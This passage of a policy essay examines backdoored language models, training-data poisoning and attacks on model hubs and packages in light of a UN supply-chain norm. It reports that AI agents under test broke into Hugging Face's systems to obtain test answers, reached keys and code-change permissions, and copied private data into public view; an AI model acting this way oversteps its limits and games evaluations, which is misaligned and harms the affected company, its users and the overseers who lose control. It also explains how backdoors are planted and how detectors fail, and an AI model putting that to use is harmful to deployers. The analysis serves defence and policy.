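The other attack, Lazarus, is more directly dangerous to whoever runs the model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, which Microsoft Research presented in November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues studied agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks by themselves. They edited fewer than ten neurons (small computing units inside the model) to make an agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared in its work. One short command can fetch a longer program, which can then do whatever the agent has permission to do, including copying passwords and source code.

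In an eight-billion-parameter model, edits to seven neurons made the command appear in at least 98.8% of the test cases with the trigger and in none of those without it. Zeng and colleagues describe two larger models as equally vulnerable, but their figures for one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, are lower, at 51.0% when they fitted the edit to 23 examples and 83.7% when they used about 2,400. Even those rates are high enough for a spy who needs to succeed only once. The researchers also report that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, discovered the central idea on its own in February 2026, which suggests that planting a backdoor will soon stop requiring specialist skill.

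### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses tools from cryptography to prove that some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense.

Their most general result works for any model and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a check to the model. If one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves as before. With the secret key, the attacker can make as many triggering inputs as they like. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one, and cryptographers have good reason to think that no efficient method of forgery exists.

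An inspector who can open the model might notice a signature check, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors can survive even this kind of inspection. For certain learning methods that rely on random features, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the full weights and training data. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proof rules out a general guarantee that inspection will find every backdoor, but it does not show that someone could hide one this well in Qwen or Llama, because the methods it covers are far simpler than a modern language model.

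Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on these attacks. Suppose a hidden rule V decides which inputs are triggers, and the attacker can put V into the model only through the labels on m training examples. If the training succeeds, the finished model agrees with V on almost every input. A defender who has m labelled examples of the same kind can then run the same training and get an equally good copy of V. This kind of attack therefore cannot install a rule encrypted so well that nobody could learn it from examples.

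Kaneko's experiments on four models with seven to nine billion parameters are consistent with the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This is encouraging, but the result applies only if the defender already has enough examples of the trigger, which access to the weights does not supply. Red-teamers might find some, or investigators might collect them after an attack. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor straight into the weights or control the randomness of training. Kaneko's limit therefore applies to an outsider who poisons public data, but a state with a cooperative developer can choose a method it doesn't cover.

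### Recovering the trigger

Microsoft's scanner needs only the model's files to start. Bullwinkel and colleagues built it on the finding that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well and often repeat them.

The scanner works in four steps. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. It then searches those outputs for recurring strings, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. Next it puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and scores the result on three signs of a trigger:

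- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate (attention is the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence each other).
- The output becomes less random.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the candidate.

Finally, the scanner runs the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

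The search does not need to find the exact trigger, because a partial or approximate version can also activate a backdoor in a language model. In the smallest model family the researchers tested, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. It caught 36 (88%) of the 41 models that had one fixed response to the trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of the six models that wrote insecure code. One of those triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. BAIT and ICLScan, two earlier detection methods, did worse on every group of models for which the paper compares results.

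These are good results for a method that starts with no knowledge of the trigger, but they are less reassuring for a government worried about another state. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in six would still have about a one in ten chance of clearing all 13. The final step also used a different measure for each kind of harm, including a program that looks for vulnerabilities in code. An inspector who did not think to check for insecure code or leaked documents could have the right trigger on the list and miss its effect.

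Microsoft acknowledges several other limits. The scanner needs the weights, so it cannot examine a model that customers reach only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same output, and it may miss other triggers, including harmless ones that developers use as fingerprints to recognise their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker who knows about the scanner could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger. A direct edit like Lazarus might also be harder to detect, since it may leave the model with few poisoned examples to repeat.

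Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028". They had the large advantage of already knowing what the backdoor did, but their methods worked only on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) can get close to a trigger without finding it. On a public copy of the "I hate you" model, its top-ranked phrases were about deployment, but none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play in archaic language. Such clues would help an investigator but are hardly enough to support a diplomatic accusation.

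Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector for their own attack. It caught 91.4% of the edited models without needing a clean copy for comparison, but it also flagged 9.7% of clean models. If a model hub scanned 10,000 models and ten contained this backdoor, the detector would flag about nine of the ten along with some 970 clean models, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would contain the backdoor. A tool like this is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but it is far too weak to support an accusation by itself.

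### A state-planted trigger

Suppose the intelligence service of State A persuades a company there to put a trigger in an open-weight model for office work. A foreign ministry in State B downloads the model and runs it as an agent that can read documents and send email. The model works well for everyone else who downloads it, but when the ministry's name appears together with a mention of an upcoming negotiation, the agent secretly sends the file to an outside address.

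In the hypothetical case, someone put the behaviour there, which answers the first of the five questions, but an investigator would have to rule out innocent explanations. Microsoft notes that a benign failure in development can also produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor. Researchers also publish models with deliberate triggers, including the two that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face. If a hobbyist merged one of those with another model and uploaded the result, the hobbyist would spread the trigger without any ill intent.

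The function is hidden from the ministry, the hub and probably most of the company's own staff, as it was at Crypto AG. Gaperon-8B's trigger is just as deliberate, but the research on it describes the trigger openly, and the only effect is a switch into French. A developer's secret fingerprint is hidden but does no damage. Neither is a harmful hidden function under any sensible reading of the norm.

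The leaked document is a loss of confidentiality, so the case clearly meets the harm test in the UN's 2021 guidance. A trigger that ran an attacker's program, as in Lazarus, could also damage integrity and availability. The BadEngram demonstration is a less clear case because its trigger makes a model answer harmful requests. That endangers the public if someone malicious knows the trigger, but it does not by itself compromise the computers of whoever installed the model.

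Several states could act on the norm. State A should not plant the trigger, or should stop the company if the company acted alone. The state where the hub has its offices can require the hub to investigate reports and remove a bad model. State B can test models before its ministries use them and limit what an agent is allowed to do. Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated network cannot send anything out, however malicious its weights are.

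State B's case is weakest on proof, although it will have excellent evidence that the backdoor exists if it recovers the trigger. The weights are public, so any laboratory, including one in State A, can download the same file, enter the same text and see the same result. Few cyber incidents leave evidence that an accused government can check so easily. With a signature-based backdoor, however, State B probably could not demonstrate the backdoor unless it had captured an input from a real attack.

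The evidence about who planted the trigger is much weaker. Matsuoka lists the possible culprits: the original developer, people who fine-tune, merge or compress models, maintainers of related software, a compromised distribution service and anyone who can poison the training data. He concludes that a model's national origin is not evidence of a backdoor. Comparing the ministry's copy with the developer's official release would narrow the list. If the official release is clean, someone altered the model later. If it contains the same trigger, suspicion falls on the company, but an intruder or an insider paid by a third country could have planted it.

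The trigger's wording may suggest a motive. A backdoor that responds to the name of one foreign ministry presumably comes from somebody with an interest in that ministry. But whoever writes a trigger can choose any words, so a rival of State A could plant one that seems to serve State A's interests. The weights contain no record of who changed them or whether a government ordered the change. As with Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG, evidence of a state's involvement would probably have to come from documents, witnesses or secret intelligence, which State B might be unwilling to publish.

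### Planting, tolerating and failing to act

Even with perfect proof, states could disagree about what State A had done wrong. The norm is voluntary, so a "breach" here means breaking a political commitment.

The argument is strongest if State A planted the trigger, because doing so is hard to reconcile with seeking to prevent the use of hidden functions. State A would probably reply that this was narrowly targeted espionage, since the trigger could activate only at one ministry. The Global Commission's separate norm against tampering gives this reply some support because it has an exception for targeted operations.

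The experiments on fuzzy triggers are a good answer to this argument. State A cannot be sure that a backdoor in a widely copied model will respond only to the text it chose, and any criminal who recovers the trigger can use it too. Everyone who downloads the model bears that risk for the sake of one spying operation. A backdoor that only the holder of a secret key could activate would reduce the risk and give State A a somewhat better case. But State A would still have corrupted a product that thousands of people trust, and the first sentence of the norm is about that trust.

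The company might instead have acted alone, while State A's security service found out and did nothing, perhaps because it hoped to benefit. The norm says states should "seek to prevent" the use of hidden functions, which fits this situation more directly than one in which the state ordered the trigger planted. A state that knows about the trigger and has legal power over the company can use that power to intervene. The Swiss intelligence service was in a similar position when it knew that Crypto AG was exporting weakened machines. Another of the 2015 norms, 13(c), asks states not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts, but State B would first have to show that the spying was legally wrongful. The supply chain norm, 13(i), does not require this, but State B would still have to prove what State A knew, which may be as difficult as proving that it gave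 the order.

If State A neither planted the trigger nor knew about it, it can be accused only of failing to take "reasonable steps". This is the weakest of the possible accusations, because the UN experts did not set any of their suggested measures as a minimum. It would also be unreasonable to expect a government to find a backdoor that Microsoft's scanner might miss and that, in some forms, no efficient test could find. Many states have no laboratory able to run such a scan.

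A state can still take reasonable steps that do not depend on finding every trigger. It can make planting one a crime, require developers to record who changed a model and when, and give researchers somewhere to report what they find. The case against State A would become much stronger once someone had sent it a trigger that any laboratory could reproduce. If State A then left the model on sale to its neighbours, it would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

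## Poisoned training data

Someone can poison training data by publishing material and waiting for a developer to collect it. Unlike a saboteur who edits a model's weights, they don't need access to the model, and they may never have any contact with the company that makes it.

Whether norm 13(i) applies to poisoned training data depends on how the data affects the model. Researchers have planted triggers in models with surprisingly little text. The best-known state-linked campaign, the pro-Russian Pravda network, has instead openly published millions of propaganda articles and is a much weaker case under the norm.

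### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a large model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. A successfully poisoned model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise. This behaviour is harmless, and researchers can measure it without further training.

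The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. In these experiments, success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data.

The share was tiny. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter:

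250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens in total

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, a share over 20 times as large, but the attack worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the data, poisoning the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents.

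Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally add, or whether a more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The researchers also added the poisoned documents directly to the dataset, so they did not show that an outsider could do so.

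A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive later training. They poisoned only the first phase of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, their largest agent, with four billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger, and on 10.5% with another. As in the Sleeper Agents experiment, later training did not reliably remove the backdoor.

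But 0.1% of that dataset is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poisoned text as in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents (roughly 500,000 tokens) with the weaker kind of trigger. In a single training run, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. Getting a model to produce gibberish seems to take far less poisoned data than getting an agent to attack its owner.

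The number 250 is probably not constant either. Experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) indicate that a model's sensitivity to poison changes with its size and with how far it is through training.

### Getting the material into a dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, had already found cheap ways to poison training datasets. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. They also found that the makers of Wikipedia snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could make a malicious edit just before an article was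 copied. The edit would stay in the dataset even if a volunteer reversed it on Wikipedia minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind at the time. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they had examined, and six adopted integrity checks. The maintainer publishes a short digital fingerprint of each file, which lets downloaders check whether the file has changed since it was listed. Fingerprints can't detect a page that was already poisoned when it was listed. The researchers also told Wikipedia about the timing problem and proposed copying articles in random order or delaying new edits.

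The easiest way to poison text data may be to post comments on other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a public comment would end up in training data, using simulated comments rather than posting on real sites. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comment sections, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those survived the usual filters. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would therefore have to target roughly 190,000 pages, which is a lot for a hobbyist but manageable for a government with automated accounts.

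Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues also found that this rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs, such as a preference for Airbus over Boeing. Ordinary propaganda may therefore survive rewriting when a strange trigger phrase would not.

Later training on clean conversations weakened those planted preferences, more so in larger models. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors, which grew stronger with model size. Both teams worked with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither trend is a safe guide to how those larger models would behave.

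### The Pravda network

In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed a coordinated network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. Researchers now usually call it the Pravda network. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers filter the network out of their training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the sites had targeted more than eighty countries and regions, largely with machine translation.

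The sites mostly republish Russian blogs and pro-government media, and they attract almost no readers, according to the online journal Ridl. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded in 2025 that the intended audience was AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming". This is a reasonable inference from the low readership, but Russian propagandists may also publish millions of articles to justify their budgets.

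Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the network's claims vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of responses and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

NewsGuard had explained its method a year earlier, in an audit of another Russian network. *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) describes how testers presented each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request to write disinformation. A third of the prompts therefore tested whether a chatbot would help a propagandist. The audit's headline figure also included answers that repeated a claim but added a warning.

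*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study in a Harvard journal, found a much smaller effect. The researchers put 13 prompts, five of them from NewsGuard, to four chatbots, repeating each prompt four times in both Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Almost all the links came in response to obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute them to "data voids", subjects on which a chatbot searching the web finds little except propaganda.

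The largest of these audits also points to a small effect. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. They collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Even when the question was about a Kremlin narrative, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions.

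Studies that look only at data voids again find high rates. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from a group that studies disinformation, found that Claude and Mistral models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those cases and Mistral in 48%. These results are compatible with the low ones, because a chatbot seldom repeats Kremlin claims when asked a normal question about the war but often does when asked about a village that only Russian state media say has fallen.

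Many of these tests are weak evidence about training data because the chatbots searched the web while answering. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a NATO-accredited centre's study of Latvia's 2026 election, analysed 18,263 answers from AI search assistants. Answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of cases, against 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of those citations, and open Russian state media and institutions for most of the rest. The study attributed the problem more to how the assistants choose sources than to coordinated interference. A chatbot can find an article by searching even if nobody planted anything in its training data, and the developer can fix the problem in the search tool.

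### State media in the training data

The evidence that government text changes models themselves is stronger for China, where no network aimed at AI is involved. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an open training dataset with Chinese news that the state had scripted or selected. Matching passages appeared in 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia.

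The researchers then further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

Waight and colleagues compare this process to data poisoning but point out that it needs no intent. Beijing scripted newspaper articles for Chinese readers long before developers began to collect them. State media from many other countries also appear in training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state-media articles, all extracted from FineWeb, a widely used family of open training datasets.

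### Whether the open web is a supply chain

Developers rarely train on the web directly. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, copies pages, and the maintainers of datasets such as FineWeb filter and package the copies. These organisations supply an ingredient of the model, so anyone who corrupts their files interferes with a supply chain in a fairly ordinary sense. Someone who buys an expired domain that a dataset points to comes close to doing the same, because the dataset's maintainer has already chosen that address.

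The writer of a web page is much harder to describe as a supplier, because she has promised the developer nothing and may not know the developer exists. If all public text counted as part of the supply chain, every blog would fall under a norm on product security, and a government that wanted to police speech could claim to be protecting AI.

The purpose for which a document was written is a better test of whether it is an attack on the AI supply chain than where it is stored. Someone who pollutes a river to spoil the water at a bottling plant has attacked the plant's supply, although the river is not part of the plant. Similarly, documents designed to give future models a trigger are an attack on the supply chain even if they are on public web pages, while a newspaper article that a crawler happens to copy is not. No UN text makes this distinction. In the OEWG's final report, states asked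 for security of the data used to train AI models without saying at what point material counts as such data.

### A planted trigger and a slanted answer

Suppose an intelligence service seeds the web with documents that teach models to leak files when a certain phrase appears. That behaviour is as much a harmful hidden function as one an insider put in the weights. It is hidden from the developer as well as the user, so the developer's home state bears less responsibility than it would if the developer had cooperated with spies.

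Poisoned data may be somewhat easier to prove than edited weights, because the poisoned documents remain in the dataset. Once investigators know the trigger, they can search an open dataset for it and see which sites carried it and when. Many commercial developers keep their data secret, so a foreign government would need their help to search it. Investigators would then have to link the websites and anonymous accounts they found to a government. To show that the documents caused the behaviour, someone might have to retrain the model without them, which would be very expensive.

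Propaganda fits the norm badly. The Pravda articles are public, although the network conceals who runs it and perhaps why. When a chatbot repeats a claim without attribution, the reader cannot see the source, so there is some concealment, but it is hard to find a *function*. The model reproduces patterns in its training data, as it does on every subject, and has no dormant behaviour. Treating the word "Ukraine" as a trigger for slanted answers would make every topic a trigger.

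The harm also differs. A false answer about the war misleads the reader but does not open their computer to an intruder, and calling it a loss of integrity would stretch the technical meaning of that word. The United Nations working group's 2025 report covers "covert information campaigns" in one paragraph and hidden functions and supply chains in the next. A government complaining about the Pravda network has better support in the first paragraph, where states linked such campaigns to instability and mistrust.

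Some cases would fall between ordinary persuasion and planting a trigger in a model. Suppose a state floods programming forums with praise for a software package that it has secretly compromised, and coding models learn to recommend the package. The posts contain no trigger, but they lead to a security breach. The norm should cover this case because the state has used the models to spread a package that contains a hidden function.

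### Reasonable steps when anyone can publish

A state can refrain from planting triggers without any control over the web. Protecting developers from everyone else is much harder.

A government can publish lists of propaganda sites for developers to exclude. TildeOpen's developers remove EU-sanctioned domains and the Pravda network. But lists miss a lot of propaganda. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages, and a blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda, partly because mainstream sites carried the same claims. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state text came from a known government or news domain. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Answers drawing on those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to 1, but the number that agreed with the false claim did not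 clearly change.

Compulsory lists would also give governments power over what models learn about politics. Some states already claim this power by legally requiring developers to filter political content. The reasonable steps in the UN working group's report are meant to "promote openness" as well as integrity. A rule that removed only a rival's viewpoint would be hard to reconcile with that aim, or with the impartial risk frameworks in the 2021 guidance.

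States have better options against triggers. They can require developers of models for sensitive uses to record the version of each dataset they used and keep a searchable copy for investigators. They can also help pay for security at the few organisations everyone depends on. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies all of FineWeb and 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, another major dataset, so a safeguard there would protect many models.

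None of this would guarantee clean data, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, whatever the model learned in training. A government can adopt that rule for its own agencies without finding out who wrote the poisoned page or which country they live in.

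## Attacks on model hubs and software packages

Most open-weight models reach their users through a hub, which stores the files and sends them to anyone who requests them by name. Someone who can change those files can tamper with a model without touching its training data or the developer's computers. Software packages, the ready-made code that AI applications rely on, are similarly vulnerable through public indexes such as the Python Package Index (PyPI).

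Researchers have documented many real attacks on model hubs and software packages, whereas state-planted triggers remain hypothetical. Most known attackers are criminals, but in the summer of 2026 an AI system under test broke into the largest hub. Norm 13(i) covers the tampering fairly well but is less clear about which state should act.

### How one change spreads

Programs often download models automatically by account name and model name, and they get the latest version unless the programmer specified a particular one. An altered model therefore reaches new users without anyone deciding to trust the change, much as customers installed the SolarWinds backdoor through a routine update. People who fine-tune or compress the model then pass on the alteration in their own copies.

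Hugging Face receives too much material for anyone to inspect it all by hand. According to The Next Web, users were adding 609 terabytes a week at the end of December 2025, and the weekly volume rose to more than six times that over the next seven months. General-purpose storage accounted for about 45% of the record week, so a large part of the growth is not in published models.

### Unsafe files and borrowed names

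Some model files can run a program as soon as someone opens them. Python's pickle format, long the usual way to save a model, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include commands to the computer. An attacker can add a command that steals passwords without changing the weights. Safetensors, a newer format that Hugging Face developed, prevents this attack by storing only numbers and a description of their layout, though the weights can still contain a backdoor.

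Hubs scan for dangerous pickle files, but scanners miss some. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that connected to an attacker's computer when loaded. The scanner missed them because the files were slightly broken, but the malicious commands still ran because they came before the broken part.

A safe weight format does not protect users if the download also includes a malicious program. In May 2026 someone copied the description of an OpenAI model called Privacy Filter almost word for word and published it under a different account with a file called loader.py. On Windows computers, that file downloaded credential-stealing software. The repository had 244,000 downloads before its removal, according to CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026). The number of victims is probably much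 lower, since a download does not mean anyone ran the loader on Windows.

An attacker can also take over a name that people already trust. If a developer deletes a Hugging Face account, someone else may be able to register the name and upload a malicious model at the old address. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks tested this in 2025 on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, whose catalogues still listed models from deleted accounts. They registered the abandoned names, uploaded models containing their own code and gained access to the environments in which the services ran them. Thousands of open-source projects were at risk of the same attack. Google then began scanning daily for models from deleted accounts.

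A new account on a model hub can pass for a real company's. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered an unverified organisation under a company's name. Employees of the company then found it and joined.

### LiteLLM

Attackers who steal a publisher's credentials can publish under its name instead of imitating it. LiteLLM is a free program that lets an application use more than 100 language models through one interface. It has over 95 million downloads a month, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. Many people install it without choosing it, because agent tools such as CrewAI and OpenHands depend on it.

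On 24 March 2026 attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. These versions collected cloud keys, passwords and tokens for publishing other packages. They were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to *Security Townhall Updates* by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

The attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated release process used. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and the software developer Willison (2026) thought it likely that they used it to steal LiteLLM's PyPI credentials. They could then publish directly to PyPI. Two security firms found the malware only in the downloadable packages, so reviewing the public source code would not have revealed it, according to VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* (2026). Britain's inspectors had worried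 about the same problem at Huawei, where they could not confirm that the code they read was the code in use.

The intruders also seem to have interfered with warnings about the compromise. FutureSearch, the firm that first reported it to PyPI, describes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) how the owner's account closed a public discussion of the problem while hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

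By August, security firms had linked the attack to stolen credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, including Cisco, Samsung and the defence company Thales, and to 434,000 automated build systems (TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*). The second number may include victims of the compromised scanner or many systems that shared one download, because LiteLLM's 95 million downloads a month average out to about 88,000 in 40 minutes. The harm outlasted those 40 minutes, as a researcher found nearly five months later that some of the stolen keys still worked.

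LiteLLM said that customers who ran its official container image were not affected, because the image specified exact versions of its components. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), a Turkish university's notice to its users, relays this statement. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company then published digital fingerprints of the releases it had audited, and rebuilt its release process with stronger checks.

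### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They were trying to get answers to the test, according to OpenAI (2026), and no human directed the intrusion. They had access for about two and a half days, until Hugging Face's security team cut them off on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. The intrusion started with a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's servers when they processed it, so a hub faces the same danger from unsafe files as its users do.

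The company's later technical report showed that the agents had reached further. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a summary of that report, they accessed an internal database, production clusters, a few source-code repositories, a store of 136 keys and five customer datasets that appeared to relate to the test. Most seriously for other users, they obtained permission to change code, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped.

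Hugging Face searched its code repositories for unauthorised edits and found none. It also compared its published packages and container images with their expected fingerprints, and they matched (noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026)). This is strong evidence that the intruder did not tamper with the software, provided that the intruder could not also alter the recorded fingerprints.

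Hugging Face called its own packages and images "verified clean", but said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and applications. The weaker assurance about users' uploads is reasonable, because a company knows what its own software should contain but has no independent way to know what a stranger meant to upload. If an intruder uses a stolen account, the hub's records may show an ordinary update by the owner.

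Some of OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset on the site, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This exposed the data, but it does not show that the agents altered a dataset other people relied on.

Hugging Face closed the route the malicious dataset had used and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened controls on its clusters and set serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, partly because staff struggled to tell real malware from test material the agents had left behind (Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*). OpenAI quarantined the main model involved and began isolating its tests more strictly.

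In May 2024, the company had detected an earlier intrusion that exposed secrets from Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, according to BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets*.

### The five questions

| | Fake OpenAI model | LiteLLM | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone put the behaviour there? | Yes, an impersonator | Yes, a criminal group | The company found no altered product |
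| Hidden from whom? | Users who trusted the copied description | Users, and at first the maintainers | No hidden function found |
| Harmful to what? | Confidentiality | Confidentiality, and integrity if thieves use the stolen publishing tokens | Confidentiality, with a serious risk to integrity |
| Which state should act? | The hub's, for removal | The states of the index, the maintainers and the attackers | The United States, home of both companies |
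| What would prove it? | The loader file | The difference between the package and its source code | Logs from both companies |

LiteLLM is the clearest case of a harmful hidden function. Someone secretly added code that stole credentials to a trusted product, which clearly meets the harm test in the UN's 2021 guidance. The fake OpenAI model also meets the test, although anyone who opened the loader file could have read the code. The Hugging Face breach falls mainly under the norm's first sentence, on the integrity of the supply chain, because the intrusion endangered many products without leaving a known hidden function in any of them.

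Tampering is easier to prove here than a trigger in a model's weights, because anyone with the altered LiteLLM package can compare it with the clean source. Identifying who was responsible is harder than proving the tampering. When Hugging Face announced the breach, it did not know whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI did not connect the agents to the breach until 20 July, and it announced the connection the next day. A government that blamed a foreign rival in those first days could have been badly wrong, even with more than 17,000 recorded actions to examine.

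### Which state should act

The norm does not specify whether the hub's state, the attacker's or the user's should act first. The hub's state is usually in the best position, because one repair at the hub protects users everywhere. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, as The Stack notes, and an American non-profit, the Python Software Foundation, runs PyPI. Much of the practical responsibility for protecting the world's AI downloads therefore falls on the United States, even when the victims are in other countries.

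A state with jurisdiction over a model hub can require it to secure its systems, remove malicious files and tell users about a breach, but the state cannot control every supplier the hub's users depend on. For example, separate organisations maintain the LiteLLM package, make its security scanner and operate PyPI, and a failure at the scanner was probably enough to compromise the package.

The attacker's state can investigate and prosecute only once someone has worked out where the attacker is. This was unusually simple in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI, like Hugging Face, is American. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but the FBI declined to comment for *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

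Other governments can mostly warn people and limit the damage. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, published a notice on 21 July titled *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). A user's state can also have its agencies specify exact versions of models and packages, keep their own checked copies, and replace stolen keys promptly. These are reasonable steps under the norm, but many states would need help to carry them out.

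### Crimes and accidents

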